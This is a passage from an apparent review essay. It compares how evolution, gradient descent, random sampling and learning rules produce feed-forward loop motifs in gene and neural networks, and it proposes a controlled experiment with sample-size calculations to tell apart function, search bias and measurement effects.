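One task was the French flag problem, in which a gene in an embryo has to switch on only where a signal is at an intermediate level, so that its expression forms a stripe. Gradient descent found an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the signal represses the gene directly and activates it indirectly. An earlier screen of stripe-forming circuits had found the same circuit, and biologists have observed it in fruit fly embryos.

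The task is enough to explain this result. A stripe requires the output to rise and then fall. If a circuit has no feedback and its genes each respond in only one direction, it needs opposing paths to do this, whatever search method produced it.

Another of Hiscock's tasks, much closer to the usual explanation of the coherent loop, required the output to switch on only if a pulse exceeded a critical length. Gradient descent's main solution used double inhibition and positive feedback rather than a coherent feed-forward loop. The best timers that Gerardin and colleagues found by searching all possible three-enzyme networks also have these features. Before that search, according to Gerardin's *Kinetic filtering*, the AND-gated coherent loop was the only known design that could do the job.

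When Warmflash, François and Siggia simulated evolution and selected for a delayed response, they got the same two designs, double inhibition and positive feedback, instead of the feed-forward loop. So exhaustive search, simulated evolution and gradient descent have all found similar timers. This is the best evidence that the search method matters less than the task, although the three studies used different models and slightly different tasks.

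Two details of Hiscock's setup may have worked against the coherent loop. The output had to stay on permanently after a long pulse, which positive feedback can achieve, whereas an AND-gated loop switches off when the signal ends. Each gene also added up its inputs, although Hiscock notes that real gene circuits often depend on several events coinciding. To allow for this, he tried a model in which a gene multiplies the effects of its repressors, but he tested it on the stripe and not on the timer. In Xiong and colleagues' evolving networks, by contrast, an effector gene needed two activators from the start, and the AND-gated loop did evolve. The different results could therefore come from the components available in each model rather than from the search method.

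Hiscock's most ambitious circuit had to count pulses whose heights and lengths varied unpredictably. The trained circuit was robust to this input noise because it responded to the end of each pulse. While the signal was on, a repressor built up and kept a downstream gene off. When the signal stopped, the repression lifted and the gene produced a burst of standard size, which another gene added to the running total. Gradient descent can thus find a circuit that ignores irrelevant variation in a signal without using a coherent loop.

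#### Gradient descent and a genetic algorithm on the same tasks

In *Learning Functions in Large Networks requires Modularity and produces Multi-Agent Dynamics*, Yang, Ooi and colleagues (2018) applied both gradient descent and a genetic algorithm to Hiscock's model. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate circuits and repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones. The tasks were the stripe and a switch that turns on when the signal passes a threshold, again without noise.

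Both methods found working circuits with 4 and 16 genes. In 100 attempts at each size, gradient descent's success rate dropped sharply at around 16 to 18 genes. Yang and colleagues report the same limit for the genetic algorithm and attribute it to instability in large networks. As the circuits reached this limit, their links changed from mostly repressing to mostly activating.

This comparison of the search methods is limited. One version of the genetic algorithm still used gradients and only added mutations to them, so the two approaches were not fully separate. Yang and colleagues say that evolutionary search produced more varied weights, but they did not count feed-forward loops or report whether either method produced more of them. They also found their evolutionary version two to eight times faster than gradient descent, while Hiscock found gradient descent much faster than an evolutionary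 algorithm on the stripe task, so the speed of each method evidently depends on how researchers program it.

#### Two solutions at once

In *Finding gene network topologies for given biological function with recurrent neural network*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed equation for each gene with a small neural network that learned how the gene should respond. They found the resulting wiring by slightly reducing one gene's influence on another and recording whether the second gene's production rose or fell.

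The simplest task was adaptation, in which the output has to react to a change in the signal and then return to its previous level even though the signal stays on. Researchers already knew of two small circuits that could do this, a negative feedback loop and an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the signal activates both the output and a slower repressor of it.

Gradient descent built both the incoherent loop and the negative feedback loop in the same network, although either would have been enough. Shen and colleagues say such redundancy is typical of their trained networks, and that ordinary penalties on the weights did little to remove it. When they repeatedly deleted the least important link and retrained the network, the incoherent loop remained. When they instead trained a network with no link allowed from the signal to the repressor, the negative feedback loop remained.

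In evolutionary simulations of a similar task, the incoherent loop usually evolved because it was easier to reach by mutation. Gradient descent, by contrast, starts with every link available, so it can strengthen both solutions at once. We might therefore expect trained networks to contain more redundant paths than evolved ones, including more feed-forward loops.

#### How many of the possible circuits does training find?

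Shen and colleagues made a more systematic comparison with a circuit of two genes and two signals. The output had to oscillate in response to one signal and rise to a steady level in response to the other. They tested all 2,304 suitably connected wirings using standard equations for gene regulation, with many random settings for each. Of these wirings, 104 worked. They also trained 200 neural networks on the task, with different starting weights and small random fluctuations while each network ran.

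The 200 networks had only 64 different wirings, and 21 of these were among the 104. A random selection of 64 from all 2,304 would include about three of the 104, so training and exhaustive search agreed far more than expected by chance. Another 15 wirings differed from a working circuit by a single link.

But the trained circuits were not a representative sample of the 104. Most belonged to one family, in which the output gene activates both itself and a second gene, and the second gene represses the output. Another family of working circuits rarely appeared until the researchers changed the second gene's starting level and trained the network to oscillate before teaching it the full task. Shen and colleagues attribute this bias to the history of the search. Training usually starts with weights near zero, so repeated runs tend to produce similar circuits.

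The result shows how two search methods could find different circuits for the same problem even if neither circuit works better. It doesn't show what noise contributes, because there were no matching runs without noise. The number of distinct wirings also depends on the cut-off below which a link counts as absent, and the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the most.

In a further test, 40 networks learned to reproduce the pattern of four genes along a fruit fly embryo, using only the final pattern and the two maternal signals that control it. Without any simulated evolution, their most common wiring closely resembled the network that biologists had worked out from decades of experiments. Shen and colleagues did not separately count the coherent loops in that wiring.

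### Evolved and trained networks that do the same job

Training a gene circuit on a biological task shows whether gradient descent can find a circuit that cells also use. A more direct test is to compare an evolved network with a trained one that produces the same output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's color, so running it on every pixel produces a complete image. Each internal neuron's activity across all pixels also forms an image, so researchers can see what that neuron contributes.

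The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which images should have offspring. The NEAT algorithm mutated the networks and could add neurons and links, so complex networks grew out of simple ones. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce a finished Picbreeder image, such as a skull.

The networks produced the same outputs but had very different internal structures. The evolved networks tended to represent a regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, once and reuse it, while the trained networks tended to split it among several unrelated mechanisms that also interfered with other features of the image. The paper calls the trained networks' structure a fractured entangled representation. Varying individual weights changed one meaningful aspect of the image at a time much more reliably in the evolved networks.

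This does not show that gradient descent was responsible, because the two searches differed in at least three ways. Evolution had no fixed target, grew its wiring gradually and was guided by people's choices, while gradient descent had to copy a finished image with a fixed set of neurons. Kumar and colleagues say that evolutionary algorithms would probably also produce fractured representations if they pursued a single fixed target. The sample is also small, since each network draws only one image and all the evolved networks come from one unusual project.

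Kumar and colleagues didn't count feed-forward loops, and their method would make them hard to count. To compare the evolved networks with ordinary layered ones, they replaced each link that skipped a layer with a chain of neurons that pass the signal on unchanged. Suppose A in layer 1 links to B in layer 2 and C in layer 3, and B also links to C. After the replacement, the direct link from A to C passes through a new neuron in layer 2, which turns the feed-forward loop into a diamond. The network still does the same calculation, but a program that searches for three-element loops would miss the diamond.

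Fractured representations contain redundant mechanisms, but the paper describes these mechanisms as becoming active in different contexts. This redundancy therefore doesn't favor noise averaging, because two paths can average out their errors only if they are active at the same time and act on the same target.

#### The same score, but not the same behavior

Networks that perform equally well may not even behave the same way. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained one network with a genetic algorithm and one with gradient descent to keep a pole upright by pushing its base left or right. Both networks achieved the maximum score in all 50 trials.

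When the researchers then gave the networks 10,000 randomly chosen situations, the evolved and trained networks usually pushed in the same direction, but the overall distributions of their actions differed significantly. Some differences in wiring might therefore reflect different behavior rather than different ways of producing the same behavior. The drawing networks are a better comparison in this respect because their outputs match at every pixel.

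On another task, learning the attributes of a set of plants and animals, networks under both search methods learned to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. The theory of deep linear networks predicts this order for gradient descent. Midler and Pan Vazquez did not examine either network's wiring.

In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation in recurrent neural networks*, Hintze and Adami compared how information flows through evolved networks and networks trained by backpropagation. They measured it with transfer entropy, which is how much the past activity of one group of neurons helps to predict the next activity of another. The evolved and trained networks had similar distributions of weights, but information in the evolved networks passed through smaller groups of neurons. The evolved networks were also more robust to changes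 in their weights.

The more robust networks did not have less concentrated flow, which suggests that robustness doesn't always come from spreading a signal over many agreeing paths. However, concentrated flow can pass through either a feed-forward loop or a simple chain, so we can't tell from this study which search method produces more loops.

### Sampling networks that have no history

Researchers can also isolate the effect of the search method by removing the search. They define a task, sample from all the networks that do it well, and count the motifs. If coherent loops are common in the sample, the task can explain them without mutation, inheritance or gradients.

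In *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks*, Nagata and Kikuchi studied networks of up to 32 genes. One gene received a signal of 0 or 1, and fitness was how much the signal changed the steady level of an output gene. Each link had a strength of +1 or −1. Only about three in 10¹⁹ networks had a fitness of 0.99 or more, far too few to find by random sampling.

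The researchers therefore used a random walk that moved one link at a time. They weighted it toward rare levels of fitness so that it visited every level about equally often, and networks in the same narrow band of fitness were equally likely to be chosen. This gave them 4,528 of the fittest 32-gene networks, with no evolutionary history to bias the result.

In these networks, coherent feed-forward loops were the most common three-link loop. Positive feedback loops were also unusually common, while incoherent feed-forward loops and negative feedback loops were unusually rare. Coherent and incoherent loops were equally common in the networks with almost no fitness, so how the researchers assigned the signs can't alone explain the difference.

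#### Why the task favored coherent loops

Persistence detection can't explain this result, because fitness depended only on the output's steady level. Nagata and Kikuchi say that the loop's delay may not matter here. They suggest instead that the loops helped produce a large response from "sloppy" genes, whose output changes only gradually with their input.

We can check this from the response curve. The paper gives two slightly different versions of the curve. With the steeper one, a gene's total input has to change by at least 5.3 for its output to change by 0.99. No regulator can contribute a change of more than 1, so the output gene needs at least six regulators that all push it in the same direction. With the other curve, it needs 11. Genes in these networks average only 2.5 regulators.

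All of those regulators respond to the same signal. If one of them also regulates another, the two form a feed-forward loop with the output gene. That loop is coherent if the link between the two regulators reinforces their existing responses to the signal. The need for a large response can produce coherent loops even without noise to average out.

This also helps explain why coherent loops gained so little without noise in Estrella Dzib and Holehouse's model. A bare majority of correct inputs was enough there, whereas the genes in Nagata and Kikuchi's model needed almost every available input to agree.

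The fittest networks were robust to noise, although noise played no part in their fitness. Nearly all of them had two stable states over some range of the signal, so a small fluctuation could not easily move them from one state to the other. Every network that could follow the signal without noise could also follow it when the researchers made it fluctuate. So even if networks with many coherent loops resist noise, that would not show that noise resistance is why they have the loops, because the need for a large response could cause both.

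#### Different tasks, different motifs

The sampled networks are evidence about only one task, and other tasks favor other motifs. Burda and colleagues also sampled working gene networks at random in 2011. According to Nagata and Kikuchi, the networks with several stable states in that study usually contained pairs of genes that inhibited each other and activated themselves. Nagata and Kikuchi's model prohibited mutual regulation and self-regulation, so its networks could not contain this design and needed other combinations of links to have two stable states. The types of regulation a model permits can therefore change its motif counts even when the sampling method is similar.

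The preferred feed-forward loop changes from coherent to incoherent when the task is to detect short signals instead of persistent ones. In *A rationally engineered decoder of transient intracellular signals*, Lormeau, Rudolf and Stelling (2021) explored 4,122 circuit designs to find one that would respond only to short pulses. The design they selected and built in yeast combined an incoherent feed-forward loop with positive feedback, and they predict that incoherent feed-forward wiring is essential for this task.

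Mathematics also connects the coherent loop to persistence detection without any search. Chou (2018), in *Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops*, treated the cell's problem as a statistical decision about whether a signal is persistent or brief. The standard solution is to calculate the log-likelihood ratio,

ln[P(observations if persistent) / P(observations if brief)].

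If the observations are four times as likely under a persistent signal as under a brief one, the log-likelihood ratio is ln 4, or about 1.4. A positive value favors "persistent" and a negative one favors "brief". Chou connects this calculation to the type 1 loop with an AND gate, which suggests that the loop is a natural solution to the problem and not just an accident of how genes evolve. But the screens of three-element circuits show that a natural solution need not be the only one or the easiest to find.

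#### What sampling leaves out

Sampling can also reveal an effect of the search method in the three-weight loop. If we draw *a*, *b* and *c* from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and keep only the loops in which *a* + *bc* is almost exactly 1, about 55 per cent are coherent. With gradient descent, the figure is 81 per cent when *a* starts at 0 and the starting values of *b* and *c* come from the same distribution. The task is the same in both cases, but gradient descent makes matching signs more likely.

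The share of coherent loops in the sample also depends on the typical size of the weights, and rises to about 74 per cent when their standard deviation is 0.5. Opposing paths need larger weights to reach the same total, and large weights are rarer when the standard deviation is small. So even a sample with no history can favor coherence for reasons unrelated to noise.

Machine-learning researchers have used similar sampling to study why trained networks make good predictions on new data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues compared the functions that gradient descent finds with those that random networks would compute if they happened to fit the training data. How often training found a function correlated strongly with how likely that function was among the random networks. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues drew the weights of small networks at random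 until the networks fitted the data, and found that these networks could generalise about as well as trained ones. Good generalisation may therefore come mainly from the architecture and the data.

Researchers have since disputed how far this holds. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that making networks wider improved the generalisation of trained networks but not of random ones, so gradient descent contributed something. Making networks deeper affected both kinds similarly. All these tests are limited to small datasets because random networks that fit the data are rare. A network with an even chance of classifying each example correctly would get 20 out of 20 right only about once in a million attempts.

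These studies are only indirectly relevant to the loop, because they compare the networks' predictions, not their wiring. The Picbreeder networks show that two networks can have identical outputs but very different internal structures. To learn whether gradient descent favors coherent loops, researchers would have to count the loops in both the random networks and the trained ones.

### A learning rule that needs neither selection nor gradients

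Coherent feed-forward loops can become common even when the process that builds them has no measure of success. Takahashi, Kori and Masuda (2008), in *Self-organization of feedforward structure and entrainment in excitatory neural networks*, simulated neurons whose connections change according to the timing of their spikes. A connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The change is

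+A₊ exp(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first,

−A₋ exp(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first,

where Δt is the time between the two spikes and τ is how quickly the effect fades as that time increases. The researchers made A₊ slightly smaller than A₋. Each connection depends only on its own two neurons, so nothing in the rule refers to the network's performance.

The main simulations had 100 neurons with slightly different natural rhythms, connected at random. When the starting connections were strong enough, the fastest neuron came to set the pace, and all the others fired after it in a regular order. The rule then strengthened connections from earlier neurons to later ones and eliminated those in the opposite direction.

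Suppose neuron A fires first, then B, then C. If A connects to B and C, and B connects to C, the rule tends to strengthen all three connections, which preserves a feed-forward loop. Any connections from B or C back to A disappear. Before learning, no three-neuron pattern was noticeably over- or under-represented. Afterwards, the feed-forward loop was over-represented on average across ten simulations.

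Some of this excess probably comes from the null model, as it did in the count of loops in attribution graphs. After learning, the surviving connections all ran from neurons that fired earlier to neurons that fired later, but the study doesn't appear to have prevented cycles in the randomised networks. A null model that preserved the firing order would show whether the learning rule produces more loops than the firing order alone.

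The loops were also coherent by design. Takahashi and colleagues included only excitatory connections, so every path had a positive effect and incoherent loops were impossible. The simulation therefore explains how the loops were wired but does not explain any preference for paths with matching signs.

Noise was not the cause either, because the runs used for the motif count had none. In other runs, a large amount of noise broke the network into many separate groups. Takahashi and colleagues note that an excess of feed-forward wiring is consistent with the circuits of the worm *C. elegans*. If a similar rule operates in the worm, selection might have favored the learning rule without favoring each loop it builds.

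### Which comparisons concern the loop?

Only the work on sampled gene networks counted coherent and incoherent feed-forward loops separately. The spike-timing study counted feed-forward loops but could not have found incoherent ones. Hiscock and Shen et al. each identified individual feed-forward loops in circuits designed by gradient descent, and the clear examples were incoherent.

| Study | How the networks arose | Noise | What it found about feed-forward loops |
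|---|---|---|---|
| Hiscock | Gradient descent, then removal of weak links | None in the genes, but irregular pulses for the counter | Incoherent loop for the stripe, other designs for the timer |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient descent and a genetic algorithm | None | No count |
| Shen and colleagues | Gradient descent, compared with exhaustive search | Present in the oscillator runs | Incoherent loop for adaptation |
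| Nagata and Kikuchi | Sampling by fitness | None in the fitness test | Coherent loops most common, incoherent ones rare |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Spike-timing rule | None in the motif count | Feed-forward loops over-represented, all coherent by design |

The studies of drawing networks, pole-balancing networks, information flow and generalisation are only analogies. They show that the search method can change a network's internal structure or behavior, but not that it changes the number of coherent loops. The timer studies are the closest match to the biological explanation, but none of them compared how often evolution and gradient descent produced an AND-gated coherent loop in the same model, with and without harmful brief signals.

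## What experiment would decide the question?

The most direct test would be to run evolution and gradient descent on the same persistence-detection task, with and without harmful brief signals, and compare how often each produces an AND-gated loop. If the brief signals make the loop more common under both methods, and breaking its gate causes false responses in both, then both methods produce it for the same reason. Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below.

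### The proposed experiment

Each network is a small set of simulated genes, and gene C produces the output. C should switch on when a signal lasts and stay off when a signal ends after 10 minutes. The experiment varies three things independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Brief spurious signals | Present and harmful, or absent |
| Intrinsic noise | Present, or absent |
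| How the networks arise | Mutation and selection, gradient descent, or random sampling |

Without brief signals, C only has to respond to a lasting signal and stay off otherwise. Researchers could also add the harmless brief signals that Xiong and colleagues used as a control.

All three methods must be able to produce the same circuits. A binding site that is either there or not suits mutation but gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so C needs a gate that can change gradually. One suitable rule is

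rate of C = β(p_A a + p_B b + p_AB ab) / (1 + a + b + ab),

where β is the maximum rate, and *a* and *b* are the amounts of A and B, each divided by the amount that keeps its binding site occupied half the time. The numbers p_A, p_B and p_AB run from 0 to 1 and set how active C is when A alone, B alone or both are bound. If p_A and p_B are 0 and p_AB is 1, C has an AND gate. If all three are 1, it has an OR gate.

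Evolution and gradient descent would start from the same random networks, with every link present but weak, and adjust the same parameters. Extra evolutionary runs could then allow gene duplication and new links, to show what those contribute. For the random sample, good networks will be too rare to find by guessing, so researchers would need a weighted random walk like the one Nagata and Kikuchi used.

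Networks that perform better might have more loops for that reason alone, so the comparison between methods should use only networks with about the same score on new test signals, such as networks that decide correctly 95 to 96 per cent of the time.

### Gradient descent with random gene expression

Intrinsic noise is a problem for gradient descent because random chemical reactions happen in jumps. The standard way to simulate them is the Gillespie algorithm, which adds up the rates of all possible reactions, draws a random waiting time, and picks a reaction with probability proportional to its rate.

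Suppose the next reaction makes a protein with probability 0.6 and destroys one with probability 0.4. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and makes a protein if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.55, raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.61 doesn't change the outcome. The slope of the outcome with respect to the probability is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the rates.

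*A differentiable Gillespie algorithm for simulating chemical kinetics* (Rijal and Mehta, 2024) replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth one. A steep S-shaped curve turns the random draw into a reaction number that need not be whole, and a bell-shaped curve then determines how much of each reaction to apply. With the sharpness settings from the paper's parameter-fitting tests, a draw of 0.59 gives reaction number 1.12 instead of 1, and the cell gains about 0.75 of a protein instead of a whole one. A real cell can't gain a fraction of a protein, but the result now changes smoothly with the rates.

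Sharper curves bring the simulation closer to the exact algorithm but make the gradients erratic. In a simple model of a gene that switches on and off, the smoothed version reproduced the overall distribution of mRNA well but missed its tails, which contain the rare events. Rijal and Mehta also worked almost entirely with steady states and left changes over time as an open question. Their original method is poorly suited to the proposed experiment because a false response to a brief pulse is a rare event that happens while the network is changing.

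Newer methods avoid much of this problem by running the exact simulation and using the smooth approximation only to calculate the gradient. Mottes, Zhu and Brenner (2026) used this approach in *Gradient-based optimization of exact stochastic kinetic models* to fit eight reaction rates to measurements of a yeast gene over the first 20 minutes after salt stress. The fit took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Working independently, Vilar and Saiz (2026), in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, recovered the rates of a genetic oscillator with an error of 1.2 per cent. They also trained a simulated gene network with 203,796 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with 98.4 per cent accuracy.

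The gradient is still biased, however. *Gradient estimators for parameter inference in discrete stochastic kinetic models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more smoothing makes the estimated gradient less variable but more biased. The bias matters more here than in ordinary parameter fitting because it could favor some circuits over others, and we might mistake that effect for a property of gradient descent itself. Researchers could repeat some runs with different amounts of smoothing. They could also check the gradient in a three-gene circuit by changing one parameter slightly and rerunning the exact simulation.

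Another option is to treat molecular noise as continuous random fluctuations. Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *From the possible to the optimal* to optimise thousands of gene networks that form patterns along an embryo, with 200 runs per condition. They drew new noise at every training step so that a network could not adapt to one particular random sequence.

Increasing the noise in the input signals moved gradient descent from networks in which genes respond mainly to the inputs towards networks with more feedback between genes. This shows that noise can change which circuits gradient descent finds, although it is not a count of feed-forward loops. It also suggests that noise might favor feedback over feed-forward loops.

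### What to measure

To measure **the share of networks with an AND-gated loop**, researchers would find the three links and then use the interaction test to check how C combines its inputs. The result will depend on how weak a link can be and still count, so the experiment should report the share at several cut-offs. For the same reason, Xiong and colleagues also counted "near-AND" gates, which qualified only if weak binding sites beside the output gene were ignored. These too were more common in their fittest networks.

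The experiment would measure how much false responses to brief signals rise when the gate is broken. Setting p_A to 1 breaks the gate by letting A switch C on alone, but leaves the wiring intact. If a network responds to 5 per cent of brief signals before this change and 60 per cent after it, the rise is 55 percentage points. The researchers should not retrain the network before testing it, because it might find another way to filter out brief signals.

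This test is necessary because networks that behave alike can work differently. Friedman and colleagues found 107 networks that each divided an embryo into four regions whose positions scaled with its length. When they deleted genes or links, some networks kept these proportions and others lost them.

The experiment would measure the share of networks with filters other than the coherent feed-forward loop, including the diamond, double inhibition, positive feedback and a simple chain from the signal through B to C. If harmful brief signals produce many diamonds but few loops, the need to filter is shaping the networks, but the loop is not their usual solution.

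Saving each network at regular intervals would show whether the loop's AND gate forms before, after or together with the ability to ignore brief signals. A gate that forms afterwards can't be what first gave the network that ability.

Gradient descent also allows a more direct test of why the gate formed. In plain gradient descent, each update is a sum of contributions from the training examples, so researchers can add up how much each kind of example changed the gate. Suppose p_A falls from 0.5 to 0.05 during training, with brief signals contributing −0.60 and lasting signals +0.15. In that case, the penalty for false responses produced the AND gate, even though lasting signals favored a faster response. The equivalent test for evolution is to measure whether each mutation that helped form the gate raised fitness by preventing false responses or in some other way.

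### What each explanation predicts

| Main cause | Where AND-gated loops are common | Effect of breaking the gate | When the loop appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function (filtering) | Where brief signals are harmful, whichever method produced the networks | Many more false responses | With the ability to ignore brief signals |
| Search bias | Under one search method, with or without brief signals, and more often than in the random sample | Little change | At any time, unrelated to that ability |
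| Architecture | In every condition, including untrained networks | Little change | Before training |
| Measurement | Only with certain cut-offs or null models | No consistent change | Depends on the cut-off |

The effect of the loop's function may also depend on the search method. If brief signals raise the share of networks with AND-gated loops from 20 to 60 per cent under evolution but leave it at 20 per cent under gradient descent, the function matters only under evolution. If gradient descent produces these loops in 60 per cent of networks even without brief signals, they arise for some other reason.

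If coherent loops instead help by averaging noise, intrinsic noise should make them more common or strengthen their weaker path, even without brief signals, but C should add its inputs instead of requiring both. To test this, researchers would remove one path, strengthen the other until C's average output returns to its original level, and check whether the output varies more. If the results match the simulations by Xiong and colleagues, though, intrinsic noise alone will produce diamonds under evolution.

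### How many networks are needed?

To distinguish a share of 20 per cent from one of 60 per cent, the experiment needs about 23 networks per condition. This gives 80 per cent power, meaning that the experiment would detect a difference of this size four times out of five. The usual formula is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. With shares of 0.2 and 0.6,

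n = (1.36 + 0.53)² / 0.16 ≈ 22.3,

which rounds up to 23, or 276 networks across the 12 conditions.

A share of 60 per cent is plausible but may be too high. When the signal could not act directly on the output gene, Xiong and colleagues found AND-gated loops in 18 of their 30 fittest networks, but those 30 were the best of 238 runs.

Comparing evolution with gradient descent requires more networks, because the experiment has to compare two differences. Suppose brief signals raise the share from 20 to 60 per cent under evolution and from 20 to 40 per cent under gradient descent. The effects differ by 20 percentage points, and detecting this requires about

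7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 0.2² = 157

networks per condition, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding.

The gate-breaking test also needs a larger sample. Xiong and colleagues could run it on only 8 of those 18 networks, because the others contained other circuits that might have affected the result. At that rate, 23 networks would provide about six usable loops, while 160 would provide about 43. A sensible sample is therefore 160 networks per condition, or 1,920 in all.

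Evolution would take most of the computing time. A single run by Xiong and colleagues needed at least 20 million simulations of gene expression.

### A version for language models

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a brief chemical pulse, so this version would test for noise averaging instead. Researchers would train several copies of a small model from the same starting weights, on the same text in the same order. One copy would have no operating noise, another would have each weight multiplied by its own random factor at each step, and a third would have dropout.

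The dropout model is a useful control because dropout damages both paths of a loop together. If noise averaging explains the loops, independent weight noise should strengthen their weaker paths more than dropout does. If dropout strengthens them just as much, or neither kind of noise strengthens them, this explanation is probably wrong.

The researchers would then make attribution graphs for the same prompts and count coherent and incoherent loops separately. They would need a null model without cycles. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009) describes one that keeps the elements in order, gives each its original number of incoming and outgoing links, and allows links in only one direction along that order. Shuffling the signs while keeping the resulting wiring fixed would then test whether the paths agree in sign more often than expected by chance.

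This null model can be too strict. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) warns that fixing the number of links leaves rather few possible acyclic networks. If 95 per cent of the links are the same in every randomised graph, a low Z-score is weak evidence about whether the loops are unusual. Researchers should therefore report how much the randomised graphs differ from the original.

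Next, researchers would set one path at a time to zero while holding backup components at their normal values. When testing for noise averaging, they would again strengthen the remaining path to keep the average output unchanged.

Finally, the researchers would repeat the analysis on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They would ideally compare models when they predict text equally well, since noise may slow learning. If the loops have strengthened just as much in the noise-free model by that point, noise isn't needed to explain them. The features may change between checkpoints, so the researchers would have to confirm that they are following the same loop.

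### A precedent: why networks become modular

Researchers have run similar experiments on modular networks, which have densely connected groups with few links between them. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon simulated evolution with goals that kept changing but were made up of the same smaller problems. The networks became modular, whereas networks that evolved towards a fixed goal did not.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modularity can evolve without changing goals. Their networks had to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained an object. The goal stayed the same, but in one treatment selection also favored networks with fewer and shorter connections. After 25,000 generations, 56 per cent of the 50 runs in that treatment had separated the left inputs from the right ones. No run did so when selection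 was based only on performance.

The task alone could not explain the modularity, because the researchers also found non-modular networks that solved it perfectly. Penalizing connections also increased modularity, though less, in a task that did not divide into separate parts. A structure can therefore spread without being needed for the task, so the loop experiment compares networks that perform equally well and tests what the gate does.

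A similar pressure works in trained networks. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that a wiring cost during training can promote task-specific modules, and that a moderate cost also improves performance. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), reinforcement-learning networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the connection cost rose, but performance collapsed above a certain cost. These findings are close to what would support a shared explanation for the loop, since the same pressure produces the same kind of structure under different search methods.

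These experiments still don't establish why natural networks are modular. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists two other causes that have produced modularity in simulations: a need to keep different patterns of activity from interfering with each other, and noise in how genes produce traits. Clune and colleagues object that we don't know how many natural environments change in the way Kashtan and Alon's explanation requires, or whether they change often enough. Their own explanation has a similar gap, because the evidence for connection costs is much stronger in nervous systems than in gene networks. They also found that changing environments and connection costs together produced more modularity than either alone, so the two explanations could both be right.

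The loop experiment would have the same limitation. It could show that harmful brief signals are enough to produce the loop under both search methods, but not that they produced it in *E. coli*.

### A warning: grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular pattern. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in networks trained to keep track of their location. Evolution and gradient descent seemed to have found the same solution to the same problem.

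Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks with different settings and traced the apparent convergence more to particular design choices than to the task. Defenders of the original models replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that sensitivity to the settings doesn't make the result an accident, because existing theory explains which settings produce grid cells. Some of the critics later reported grid cells in networks with a different training objective, so the dispute is mainly about how much researchers have to build in.

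The details of the search can affect what it finds. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) compared high and low learning rates, with strict and loose limits on the size of each gradient. Only a low learning rate with a strict limit produced the triangular pattern, while higher rates produced square-like grids.

The definition of a grid cell also affects how many are found. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), one change to the setup reduced the number of grid cells in one group of neurons from 58 to 3 under the usual cut-off. With a looser cut-off, 542 cells in the model had grid-like activity. Networks trained from different random starting points all developed some cells with regularly repeating patterns, so the effect was not due to one lucky run.

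Researchers should define an AND gate and set the cut-off for a link before they see the results. They should also repeat the experiment with different learning rates, starting weights and numbers of genes. If brief signals increase the share of AND-gated loops at only one learning rate, the result would be evidence about that learning rate more than about gradient descent in general.
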